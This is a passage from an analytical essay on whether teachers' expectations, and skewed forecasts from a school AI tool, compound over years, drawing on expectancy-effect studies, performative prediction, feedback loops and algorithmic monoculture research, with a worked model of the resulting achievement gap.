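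One reason to expect expectancy effects to fade is that most teachers' expectations are accurate. If serious mistakes about a student are unusual, the next teacher is unlikely to make the same one and may well err in the other direction. Jussim adds that students have their own goals and often resist other people's false beliefs about them. Schools also review old material, which gives students who fell behind a second chance to learn it.

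The 36 points depend on two separate assumptions. One is that nothing fades, and the other is that a new effect of the same size occurs every year. If each year adds a difference of *g*, the difference after *n* years is

*g*(1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹)

With *g* at six IQ points, the result after six years varies greatly.

| Persistence (*p*) | Difference if the effect recurs every year | Difference if it occurs only in the first year |
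|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | less than 0.1 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Even moderate fading removes most of the build-up. But if the effect recurs every year, the total never falls below its first-year size, however fast each year's effect fades.

### Several teachers at once

Effects can also add up across teachers within one year. A research grant summarised on Grantome, a database of funded projects, was based on the idea that several people can hold the same false belief about someone, so studies of one person's expectations may miss the combined effect.

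Jussim disagrees about classrooms. According to the summary of his later book chapter, *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, the usual classroom coefficients of 0.1 to 0.2 already include the combined effect of a student's teachers. If Maya's maths teacher underrates her, her science teacher may do so too, and a study that measures only the maths teacher's expectation will attribute both teachers' effects to that expectation.

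A study of one teacher captures the effect of a second teacher's expectations only to the extent that the two teachers' inaccuracies are correlated. Suppose each teacher has an effect of *β* per SD of inaccurate expectation, and their inaccuracies have a correlation of *r*. A study of one teacher will find an effect of *β*(1 + *r*), but shifting both teachers' expectations by one SD has an effect of 2*β*. With a correlation of 0.2, the study would find 1.2*β*, and the effect of shifting both would be two-thirds larger. Existing coefficients may therefore be too low for a shared risk score, at least for outcomes that several teachers influence, such as whether a student applies to college.

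### Optimistic and pessimistic teachers in North Carolina

Hill and Jones's 2021 paper, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, provides the strongest evidence on persistence. It uses about 2.5 million results from state maths and reading tests taken by students in grades 3 to 8 between 2007 and 2013. The state also asked teachers to place each student at one of four levels, from insufficient to superior mastery, just after the test and before they knew the scores. The tests were multiple choice, so perceptual bias could not affect the marking.

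Hill and Jones found that students whom teachers placed one level higher scored 0.84 SD higher. The difference fell to 0.28 SD when they controlled for the previous year's score, and to 0.08 SD when they instead compared each student only with the same student in other years. Most of the original relationship therefore came from lasting differences between students, which teachers had noticed.

The remaining 0.08 may still not be an effect of expectations. A student who misses a month of school through illness, for example, will do worse on the test, and her teacher will expect her to. To get around this, Hill and Jones estimated each teacher's general optimism by checking whether she rated her students in other years higher than their records and characteristics predicted. They used this optimism as an instrument, meaning something that shifts a teacher's rating of a student but should have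 no other connection with the student's score. Students have more optimistic teachers in some years than in others, and Hill and Jones tested whether students' scores rose and fell accordingly.

A teacher who was one SD more optimistic rated students about a tenth of a level higher. Each additional level of expectation raised the test score by 0.067 SD. Since one SD of the ratings was about 0.8 of a level, this is about 0.05 SD of achievement per SD of expectation, the bottom of the range given earlier for *e*. The figure may be low partly because teachers have had months to correct their mistakes by the end of the year.

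Two checks support the result. Students' scores this year had almost no relationship with the optimism of next year's teacher (0.008 SD), as expected if optimism works by influencing students. The optimism measure was also unrelated to teachers' experience, qualifications and general effectiveness. A remaining weakness is that optimistic teachers may encourage the whole class in ways that help everyone. The effects were similar for poorer and better-off students, and slightly but not significantly smaller for Black students than for white students. This is further reason to doubt that stigmatised students are generally more susceptible.

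Hill and Jones then asked whether a teacher's expectation still affected scores a year later, when the student had a different teacher. The estimated effect was −0.002 SD per level, with a standard error of 0.009. They concluded that the benefit did not last.

That conclusion may be too strong, because their method makes lasting effects look smaller than they are. It compares a student's score with her scores in other years, including the year with the optimistic teacher, when her score was higher than usual. If the benefit vanished completely, the following year's score would look slightly low by comparison and the estimate would be negative. The table gives a rough calculation for students with five years of scores, assuming that one teacher's optimism is unrelated to the next teacher's and that the first-year estimate is 0.067.

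| True persistence | Next-year estimate the method would produce |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.017 |
| 0.25 | −0.001 |
| 0.5 | +0.013 |
| 1 | +0.034 |

The actual estimate of −0.002 is closest to what a persistence of about 0.25 would produce. Given the standard error, persistence could be anywhere from zero to about a half, but the estimate rules out an effect that stays at full size.

The one exception was students who had the same teacher two years running, who accounted for about 3% of student records. For them, each additional level of teacher expectation at the end of the first year raised the second year's score by about 0.18 SD. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly −0.01 to 0.38) and significant only at the 10% level. Hill and Jones suggest that an expectation measured a year before the test is less accurate, which leaves more room for it to influence the student.

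A simpler explanation is that the teacher still held the same opinion. If a quarter of the first year's effect persisted, two years with an equally optimistic teacher would produce an effect of 0.067 + 0.25 × 0.067, or about 0.08 SD. That is well within the interval, so the exception can be explained without effects growing on their own. It does suggest that an expectation can affect a student for longer when the person who holds it remains in contact with them.

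### The studies that Jussim counts as evidence of fading

According to the summary of Jussim's chapter, four studies tested whether expectancy effects build up in classrooms, and none found that they did, while all found at least some fading. The four studies, which are not equally good evidence, are Rosenthal and Jacobson's original experiment (1968), an observational study by Ray Rist (1970), an analysis by West and Anderson (1976) and a long-term study by Smith, Jussim and Eccles (1999).

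At Oak School, the youngest bloomers lost their advantage the following year with new teachers, while the older bloomers' advantage grew. Given the problems with the IQ test and the small numbers in each grade, neither change means much.

Rist followed a single class of Black children from kindergarten into second grade. Within days of the start of school, their kindergarten teacher had seated them at three tables according to how well she expected them to do, and the groups largely carried over into the later grades. Rist thought this showed early judgments hardening into something like a caste system. His study describes in detail how schools can pass an expectation from one teacher to the next, but one class is too small a sample to show whether the effect on learning grew or shrank.

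Smith, Jussim and Eccles provide the most useful evidence of the four. According to its grant summary on Grantome, the project behind their study set out to test the hypothesis that the effects accumulate, with differences between students increasing each year. They found that the effects faded instead. However, Jussim reports that some effects of sixth-grade teachers' expectations were still detectable in twelfth grade, and the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, describes expectations in sixth and seventh grade that predicted achievement six years later.

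Jussim and Harber were more cautious in their 2005 review of the field than Jussim was two years later. They wrote that expectancy effects do not accumulate greatly and "may be more likely to dissipate than accumulate".

### Evidence that effects last

Several later studies found longer-lasting associations. De Boer, Bosker and van der Werf (2010) followed Dutch students from the end of primary school through secondary school. The association between primary teachers' inaccurate expectations and students' performance fell after the first year and then stayed about the same. Hinnant, O'Brien and Ghazarian (2009) studied nearly 1,000 American children in first, third and fifth grade and found no build-up, but some evidence that the effects on maths lasted. *Early Teacher Expectations Disproportionately Affect Poor Children's High School Performance* (Sorhagen, 2013) found that first-grade teachers'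 over- and underestimates of children still predicted their test scores at age 15. The maths and language associations were stronger for poorer children.

*Successive teacher expectation effects across the early school years* (Rubie-Davies, Weinstein and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to finding build-up. It followed 110 children from preschool to fourth grade. A teacher's expectation affected achievement in later years only indirectly, by affecting the child's score that year, which predicted the next year's score. The effects of several years' teachers added up, and overestimates and underestimates had similar effects. The formula above predicts this build-up if persistence is greater than zero and effects recur. The sample is too small to estimate the total effect precisely.

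Two studies followed large, nationally representative US samples of children from kindergarten to eighth grade and found that the association between teachers' expectations and later achievement grew over time. *Exploring Longitudinal Changes in Teacher Expectancy Effects on Children's Mathematics Achievement* (Jamil, Larsen and Hamres, 2018) covers maths, and *Exploring Longitudinal Associations between Teacher Expectancy Effects and Reading Achievement* (Jamil, Stephan and Bennett, 2024) covers reading among 8,503 students. In both studies, expectations at one point did not significantly predict expectations at the next. The association with achievement in maths was weaker for white boys than for white girls and minority students, but the reading study found no such differences between groups.

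The models behind these results link expectations at each stage with achievement at the next, so the increase means that expectations in later grades predicted subsequent achievement better than expectations in early grades did. It does not mean that the effect of a kindergarten teacher's mistake grew as the child got older. Teachers of older students may have more influence, perhaps because their opinions affect which courses a student takes. They may also know more about their students than the researchers' tests captured.

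### A lasting effect or a lasting difference

Most of these long-term studies rely on statistical controls, so here too researchers can mistake a teacher's knowledge of a student for her influence on him. Over many years, the mistake can look like a lasting effect. If a first-grade teacher rates a boy highly because he is persistent, and he is still persistent at 15, her rating will predict his results even if it never affected them.

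This can produce the Dutch pattern. For example, an expectation might have a real effect of 0.10 SD with a persistence of 0.3, and also reflect an unmeasured difference between students worth 0.05 SD every year. The association would then be 0.15 SD at first, 0.08 after one year, 0.06 after two and 0.05 from then on. A researcher would see a fall followed by stability, even though the real effect had almost disappeared.

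Another explanation would make the Dutch result a true effect. Dutch primary teachers recommend a secondary track for each student, and the tracks differ in what they teach. A student whose teacher underrated her may spend years in a less demanding track, which would renew the gap each year, long after she had left that teacher's class.

Studies that trace an effect through students' scores have a similar problem. Scores in successive years are strongly correlated, mainly because students tend to keep the same advantages from year to year. If the correlation is 0.7, a statistical model may imply that 70% of a teacher's effect lasts into the next year. But a gain from one teacher can fade much faster than a difference that comes from a student's home.

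To distinguish a lasting effect of teachers' expectations from a lasting difference between students, researchers need a change in expectations that is unrelated to the student. Random assignment provides this, as at Oak School, if researchers keep testing the children afterwards. Hill and Jones's use of teachers' general optimism is the best substitute so far. Long-term studies that rely on statistical controls are better at detecting a lasting difference than at identifying its cause, so they put a weak upper limit on *p*.

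### How fast teachers' effects fade in general

Research on teacher quality offers independent evidence of how long expectancy effects might last. When a teacher raises her students' test scores, by whatever means, economists can track the gain after the students leave her class. An expectancy effect is one kind of teacher effect, so there is no obvious reason for it to last much longer than the others.

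Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, used a Los Angeles experiment that randomly assigned teachers to classes. A year later, the teachers' effects on scores had faded by about half, and about half of the remainder faded in the second year. Jacob, Lefgren and Sims (2010), in *The Persistence of Teacher-Induced Learning*, estimated that about a fifth of a teacher's effect remained after one year, and most of their estimates ruled out more than a third. A French study from 2004 found no effect from the previous grade's teacher, according to *Long-term effects of first-grade teachers on students' achievement* (2018), which set out to replicate it with more data in another country.

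A teacher's effect on test scores can fade while other benefits last. Next year's test covers different material, and a good teacher may have improved something it does not measure. Some consequences of an expectation are also hard to reverse. A student who drops advanced maths because her teacher doubted her cannot easily return to it two years later, even if her score on an ordinary test has recovered. Such decisions may partly explain the 14-point effect on college completion that Papageorge and colleagues found.

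### Whether the next teacher expects the same

For test scores, values of *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 fit the evidence, with 0.3 as a working value. Estimates from the general research run from about 0.2 to 0.5, and the recalculated North Carolina result is near the middle of the range. At 0.3, a one-time effect falls to 9% of its original size after two years.

An effect that recurs every year instead builds toward 1/(1 − *p*) times its first-year size, which is 1.4 times at a persistence of 0.3 and twice at 0.5. After about five years, the size of the effect therefore depends much more on whether one teacher or every teacher held the expectation than on the value of *p*, within its plausible range.

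Teachers' own mistakes about individual students seem to recur fairly rarely, and teachers change their minds even within one school year. Timmermans and colleagues studied 2,536 students and 89 teachers in New Zealand and found that teachers' ranking of their students in maths was stable, but that students' results influenced expectations more than the reverse. They also describe a study of Chinese high schools that measured expectations three to five months apart. After the researchers controlled for students' current performance, the average correlations between a teacher's earlier and later expectations were only 0.15 to 0.40. Part of the instability may be noise, since each rating came from one question, but false beliefs that last all year appear to be uncommon.

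A change of teacher should weaken the link further. In North Carolina, the correlation between the optimism of a student's teachers in successive years was −0.06. This measures the teachers' general outlook, so two teachers could still make the same mistake about a particular student. Jamil and colleagues provide more direct evidence, finding that expectations at one stage do not predict those at the next.

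Some expectations persist. *A Longitudinal Study of the Simultaneous Influence of Mothers' and Teachers' Educational Expectations* (2009), which covered 426 low-income young people in US cities, found that adults' expectations of them were stable over three years, although this may simply reflect stable performance. Beliefs about a whole group may be particularly likely to recur, because each new teacher can apply them without knowing anything about the student's previous teacher. *Teachers' Perceptions of Students' Mathematics Proficiency May Exacerbate Early Gender Gaps* found that teachers rated girls lower than boys with similar maths skills, which may explain a substantial part of the growth in the gender gap during the early grades. The study is correlational, but its results are consistent with successive teachers sharing a bias.

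Diagnostic labels can have the same effect for an individual student, because they stay in the record and look scientific. Jussim warns that students may find expectations based on such labels harder to overcome. An AI tool used in every grade at a school could likewise give each new teacher the same skewed view of a student, removing the main reason expectancy effects have usually faded.

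## How this year's results become next year's AI advice

The fifth premise is that this year's results shape next year's AI advice. They can do this through test scores that reflect what a student has learned, through teachers' grades, notes and placements, and through retraining, in which developers update a model with newer data. Earlier results barely affect some advice. If a teacher describes a student in a new chat, for example, last year's error can carry over only through what she types.

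Maya, the student from earlier examples, illustrates each path. She is starting seventh grade and would normally score 500, the average, on the state maths test, which has an SD of 100. The school's AI tool forecasts 400. Her teacher sees the forecast before he meets her and expects 460, an uptake of 0.4. If the effect per unit of expectation is 0.15, Maya scores 494 in June. The tool's 100-point error is much larger than the skew between groups estimated earlier, which makes its later effects easier to follow.

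### A real drop in achievement

When Maya starts eighth grade, the tool has her score of 494. If its next forecast is accurate, it doesn't give her new teacher a false expectation, so there is no new expectancy effect. Likewise, if skewed advice has created a real gap of 0.02 SD between groups, a system that reports a gap of 0.02 SD adds no new error. Bias compounds through this path only if the system overstates the gap.

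A forecast can overstate a gap even when the test was accurate, because expectancy effects seem to fade faster than ordinary differences between students. Suppose 30% of Maya's six-point loss would remain after a year, but the model was fitted to data in which 70% of the differences between students remain. It forecasts about 496 when she is on course for about 498. The forecast overstates her remaining loss by 2.4 points, which is 0.4 times the original loss, so the amplification is 0.4. Because the original loss was only six points, this adds far less than the 100-point error that started the process.

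A model may also rely too heavily on group averages. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) trained models on the same national survey that Papageorge and colleagues had used. Among students who graduated from college, the models wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic students and 20% of Black students, compared with 12% of white students and 6% of Asian students. Among those who did not graduate, the average predicted chance of success was 68% for Asian students, 61% for white students, 39% for Black students and 32% for Hispanic students.

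Unequal failure rates alone can produce unequal false alarms, so these figures don't prove that the models overstated the real gap. A better test compares predicted and actual graduation rates within each group. If a model predicts 50% for a group in which 60% graduate, and 70% for a group in which 70% graduate, the predicted gap is 20 points, twice the actual gap.

### Grades, notes and placements

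Jussim thinks biased marking is the most likely reason that teachers' expectations predict grades better than they predict test scores, since teachers assign the grades but not the scores. The difference remains after researchers control for earlier grades and achievement.

Comparisons of anonymous and ordinary marking support this. Hill and Jones's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* cites two studies in which boys did worse when the marker knew who they were, and an Indian experiment in which teachers discriminated against students they thought belonged to lower castes. These studies concern teachers' own biases, but expectations from an AI tool could affect marking in the same way.

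Maya's example shows how much skew might return through grades. Her teacher's expectation was 0.4 SD too low. Suppose that expectations correlate with grades at 0.6 and that, as Jussim estimates, half of this link comes from perceptual bias and self-fulfilling prophecy. Her grade then falls by 0.12 SD, half because she learned less maths and half because of perceptual bias. If the next forecast gives grades half of the weight, this perceptual bias lowers it by 0.03 SD, or three points, which is 3% of the original error.

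Grades carry little of the AI's error into the next year because the error shrinks when the teacher forms a judgment, again when she gives a mark, and again when the tool makes its next forecast. Text written by AI can skip these steps. Suppose Maya's teacher pastes the tool's summary, which describes her as struggling with grade-level maths, into her end-of-year report. The next year, the tool treats the summary as a teacher's observation. If reports have half of the weight in its forecast, about half of the error could carry over, even if the teacher never believed the summary. A tool that uses only test scores would not carry the error over this way. AI-suggested marks probably carry over more of the error than teachers' own grades but less than pasted text, since about half of the error survived when Greek teachers reviewed such marks.

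Placements can turn a biased record into a real gap. If Maya's report puts her in a slower maths class that leaves out algebra, her next test score may fall by much more than six points, and a low forecast will then be accurate. Human placement advice can also be biased, as in a study Hill and Jones describe, where school counsellors rated Black girls as the least prepared for an advanced course although their transcripts were identical to other students'. Hill and Jones also cite a theoretical model in which students take low grades caused by bias as a sign of low ability, try less hard and eventually learn less.

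### Retraining on results that the model influenced

Maya's record affects forecasts about her, and retraining lets her results affect forecasts about other students too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as one in which decisions based on a model's predictions affect its later training or validation data. *Designing a Feedback-Driven Decision Support System for Dynamic Student Intervention* (Adeyemi and AlOtaibi, 2025) proposes a school tool of this kind. When teachers enter new results, the tool automatically updates its model to try to make the predictions more accurate.

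The general theory began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper examines what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its previous version helped to produce. If a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, the model eventually stops changing when retrained. Without these conditions, it may keep changing indefinitely.

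A stable model can still do harm. The bank's predictions may match its customers' defaults perfectly because its interest rates caused some of them.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what determines the stable point. In a simple version of his model,

next forecast = *s* + *β* × current forecast

where *s* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and *β* is the strength of the feedback. If *β* is between −1 and 1, the forecasts settle at *s*/(1 − *β*), and each round of retraining multiplies the starting error by *β*.

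In Maya's case, *β* is her teacher's uptake multiplied by the effect per unit of expectation, or 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Suppose the tool underrates every student like her by 100 points. Retraining it entirely on their test scores would cut the error to six points after one round and to less than half a point after two. Retraining on test scores therefore counteracts the loop, whereas a model developers never update could repeat the 100-point error every year.

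Retraining removes the model's own mistakes, but not other unfairness in the data. Hardt's *s* includes everything in the outcome that does not depend on the model. If the model is trained on grades, and teachers mark boys down whatever the tool advises, its forecasts will settle at values that include the teachers' bias.

The strength of the feedback can also differ between students. Suppose two students would each score 50 points below average without the tool. At a *β* of 0.06, the forecast for one settles at 53 points below average. For the other, whose teacher treats high and low achievers very differently, *β* might be 0.16, and the forecast settles at 60 points below. Hardt's main result concerns much stronger feedback, where forecasts can still settle under retraining if developers add a penalty for large predictions. The estimates for uptake and expectancy effects do not suggest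 that schools need this penalty.

### Why predictive policing can run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of an urn to explain why policing software such as PredPol can reinforce its own errors. The urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, an officer draws a ball to decide which area to visit, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

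When a model assigns police patrols based on past discoveries of crime, each discovery makes police more likely to return to the same area, and they discover crimes only where they patrol. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in another, all patrols eventually go to the second. Even if the two rates are equal, the final split of patrols doesn't reflect that, and depends instead on chance and the starting numbers. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, the model eventually sent all officers to the one of two areas with more crime, although patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% there.

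Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where police patrol. The table applies the paper's formula to crime rates of 10% and 11%.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Patrols sent to the area with more crime |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

If patrols were proportional to crime, the area with more crime would get 52% of them. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that residents' reports reduce the distortion but don't eliminate it. When the crime rates are this close, though, even a modest amount of independent data prevents most of it. The formula assumes that residents report crime equally well in both areas.

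Schools have much more independent data. Maya takes the state test whatever the tool predicts, so her score is like a resident's report. Other school records are more like police discoveries. Teachers who expect trouble from a student may watch him more closely and write down behaviour they would miss in others. If a low forecast keeps Maya out of algebra, she will never get the algebra grade that could prove it wrong. A system that relies on behaviour notes or course histories is more likely to sustain its own errors than one that relies on tests everyone takes.

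Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard more of the incidents that police discover in areas they visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system drops 90% of the incidents discovered there. A school could similarly give less weight to behaviour notes about students whom staff watch closely, but it would need to know how much attention each student gets.

### One system instead of many teachers

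Maya starts ninth grade at a high school where none of the teachers know her. If the high school uses the same tool and records, she may lose the fresh start that new teachers would normally give her.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one decision-maker using it alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the same person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker.

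Suppose each of Maya's next three teachers has a 10% chance of seriously underrating her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three underrate her is 0.1%. If they all adopt the judgment of one tool that seriously underrates 10% of students, that chance rises to 10%. The average number of mistakes is the same, but they fall on the same students each time. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, sharing training data reliably made models more likely to fail the same people. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it.

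Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger of sharing an algorithm is exaggerated. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. This argument applies to a gifted programme with 20 places, but not to expectations, because a teacher can underrate any number of students. They also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove in a single system, which applies better to schools.

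Buying AI from a different company may not give a school an independent judgment. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

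*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models' flaws have in common, because each error was the forecast minus the outcome. When an unlikely event happened, even independent forecasters would have made large errors in the same direction. Neither study tested advice about students. In the counselling test, bias varied considerably between companies' models, so changing supplier could help, but a school would have to test the new tool to find out.

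### When a low prediction brings help

A low forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If the forecast of 400 had led Maya's school to give her a tutor, she might have scored 510, and the next forecast would have been higher. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict students' chances of graduating so that they can help those at risk and prove the low predictions wrong.

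The strongest evidence that this can work is a randomised trial of an early-warning system that identified students at risk so that staff could arrange support. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues assigned 37 US high schools to use the system and 36 to continue as usual, with 37,671 students in total (*Getting students on track for graduation*, 2017).

| After one year | Schools with the system | Other schools |
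|---|---|---|
| Students who failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Students who missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Students with too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

The differences in course failure and absence were statistically significant. It is less clear how the system produced them, because most schools put little of it into practice and did not report offering more kinds of support than the other schools. Teachers decide who fails a course, so more lenient grading could explain some of the difference in course failure, but not the lower absence.

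University studies have found similar results. Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025), in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, cite a randomised trial in which motivational contact improved retention among students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing their studies. They also matched 1,859 students who received AI-guided support with similar students who did not. The supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.34).

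This estimate is less reliable than a trial result. By the end of the year, the supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses since starting university. Only 0.78 of that difference arose during the year of support, so the groups probably differed beforehand, or some students had received help in earlier years.

*Lost in Translation* (2022) argues that showing risk scores directly to students, teachers or administrators can make outcomes worse. Education experts interviewed for the paper also warned about careless use of risk predictions.

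Which group a skewed prediction harms also depends on how a school responds to it. As Gándara and Anahideh point out, a model that underrates Black and Hispanic students could steer them away from advanced courses. If a college uses the same predictions to decide whom to support, it may give those students help they do not need and overlook white and Asian students who are more likely to fail.

When support works, retraining on the results can make the students who received it look as if they didn't need it. Suppose 40% of students with a certain record fail without help and 20% fail with it, and a school helps anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The model first predicts 40%, so the students get help and 20% fail. After retraining, the model predicts 20% for similar students, so the school gives the next group no help and 40% of them fail. The forecasts could switch back and forth every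 year unless the training data record who received support.

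## Estimating the achievement gap a skewed system could cause

No one has measured the whole loop, but estimates for its separate links allow a rough calculation of its overall effect. The following model is an original calculation, not a published result. It estimates how far apart the achievement of two groups of students with the same records would drift if an AI system gave one group less favourable advice every year.

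### How the links combine

The model tracks the achievement gap that the system has caused (*G*) and the skew in its advice (*B*), both in SDs. Here *t* is the year.

*G*ₜ = *p* × *G*ₜ₋₁ + *e* × *w* × *B*ₜ

*B*ₜ = *b* + *c* × *B*ₜ₋₁ + *a* × *G*ₜ₋₁

In the first equation, this year's gap is what remains of last year's gap plus a new expectancy effect. That effect depends on the share of the skew that teachers absorb (*w*) and the change in achievement for each SD of difference in their expectations (*e*). In the second equation, this year's skew is the system's own skew (*b*), plus the part of last year's skew that returns through the records (*c*), plus any skew the system adds by overstating a gap it helped cause (*a*).

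In the first year there is no earlier gap or skew, so the gap is *e* × *w* × *b*. For example, if the advice differs by 0.1 SD and teachers adopt a fifth of that difference, their expectations differ by 0.02 SD. If *e* is 0.15, the students end the year 0.003 SD apart.

The gap reaches a plateau when neither it nor the skew changes from one year to the next. The second equation then becomes *B* = (*b* + *aG*) / (1 − *c*). Putting this into the first gives

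*G* = *ewb* / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) − *ewa*]

The gap levels off only if the first part of the bracket, (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), is larger than the second, *ewa*. The first part is larger when old gaps and old skew fade quickly. The second is the new gap that each SD of existing gap creates. If the two parts are equal, the gap grows every year without limit, and if the second is larger, the growth speeds up.

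The model compares a skewed tool with an otherwise identical unskewed one. A comparison with using no tool would also require an estimate of the teacher's own bias, because a tool less biased than the teacher could narrow the gap.

### From typical to extreme cases

The evidence on the separate links suggests working values of 0.2 for *w*, 0.15 for *e* and 0.3 for *p*. A tool that has a student's grades and attendance might be skewed by anywhere from zero to 0.2 SD, so the central case uses 0.1. The low and high cases use values near the ends of each range. The last two rows keep the working values of *e* and *p* but assume that the teacher has not yet met the students and gives the tool little information. None of the cases includes a return path.

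| Case | *b* | *w* | *e* | *p* | Gap after one year | After two years | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Central | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| New students, vague description | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| New students, social class only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.107 |

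The state test that Maya takes has a standard deviation of 100 points. In the central case, the gap on that test is 0.3 points after one year and settles at 0.4. In the high case, the gap starts at 2 points and settles at 4.

The high case is unlikely because it requires all four inputs to be near the top of their ranges at once. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being that high, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But the inputs may not be independent. A school that relies heavily on a tool might also use it to set different work for different students, which would raise both *w* and *e*.

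The last row uses the gap of about one SD that Adamczyk and colleagues found between low-income and affluent students when their AI models had no other information about the students. For the gap to reach the plateau, a student's teachers would have to ask for advice this way every year, before meeting her. That would be an unusual way to use the tool, but poor information could matter more than anything else in the model.

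### What the return path adds

With a *c* of 0.1 and an *a* of 0.4, adding a return path raises the plateau in the central case only slightly, from 0.0043 to 0.0049 SD. Grades alone would carry about 3% of an error into the next year, so this *c* also allows for some notes and placements. The value of *a* comes from the example in which a forecast treated Maya's loss as longer-lasting than it was.

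The high case changes much more. If later tools treat AI-written reports as teachers' own observations, *c* could be about 0.5. The gap then reaches 0.078 SD after five years and settles at 0.095 SD, more than twice the plateau without a return path. Most of the increase comes from carry-over, since the plateau would be 0.08 SD even without amplification.

Unlimited growth would require far more amplification than this.

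| Case | Amplification needed for unlimited growth |
|---|---|
| Central, no carry-over | 23 |
| High, no carry-over | 5 |
| High, half of the skew carried over | 2.5 |

At an amplification of 23, a real gap of 0.01 SD would add 0.23 SD of skew to the system's advice. A forecast based mainly on test scores has no obvious way to exaggerate that much. The gap could also grow without limit if the system carried over all of its skew from year to year. With 0.1 SD of new skew added each year, its advice would be skewed by 0.5 SD after five years. A tool that keeps repeating its old recommendations is therefore a more realistic danger than one that greatly exaggerates small differences in achievement.

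### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from the central case without a return path, where the gap plateaus at 0.43 points on a test with an SD of 100.

| Input | Range | Plateau at the low end, in points | Plateau at the high end, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew (*b*) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Uptake (*w*) | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Effect per unit of expectation (*e*) | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
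| Persistence (*p*) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Carry-over (*c*) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Amplification (*a*) | 0 to 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The size of the skew matters most, partly because it can be zero or far above this range. If teachers gave the tool only a student's social class, a skew of one SD would raise the plateau to 4.3 points, even with the other inputs unchanged. The effect per unit of expectation is better known, because several methods give similar values.

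The other inputs have weaker support. The figure for skew comes mainly from one experiment and a guess at the SD of its ratings. The figure for uptake relies on studies of laboratory tasks and of teachers who did not know the student. The figures for carry-over and amplification come from worked examples because no one has measured either in a school. A good measurement of skew or uptake could change the estimate severalfold, while better evidence on amplification would hardly change it because amplification has so little effect in the central case.

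### A check against the false-prediction experiments

The Pygmalion experiments partly test the model, because their results combine uptake with the effect on learning. Raudenbush found an average effect on IQ of 0.32 SD when teachers had not yet met the pupils and −0.04 SD when they had known them for more than two weeks.

Comparing these results with the model requires a guess about how large a difference the predictions implied. Suppose that naming a child as a bloomer amounted to predicting results 1.5 SD above those of similar classmates. With an *e* of 0.15, the model predicts an effect of 0.11 SD if uptake is 0.5, and 0.01 SD if it is 0.05. The lower figure is close to the effect of the late predictions, but the earliest predictions had an effect about three times the higher figure.

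Coaching and unusually strong persuasion may explain part of the difference. When testers did not know which children were on the list, early predictions had an average effect of 0.21 SD. The model would give a similar effect, 0.23 SD, if teachers had adopted the prediction entirely.

The model's estimates could therefore be too low by a factor of two or three when the advice is about students teachers have not met. Correcting for this would raise the estimated first-year gap for vaguely described new students from 0.023 SD to between 0.05 and 0.07 SD. The experiments give no reason to raise the central case, which is about students the teacher already knows.

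### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. High-school counsellors mainly used the results to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The system labelled students low, moderate or high risk, depending on whether their score was above, close to or below 78.5 out of 100. About 11% of students got the high-risk label.

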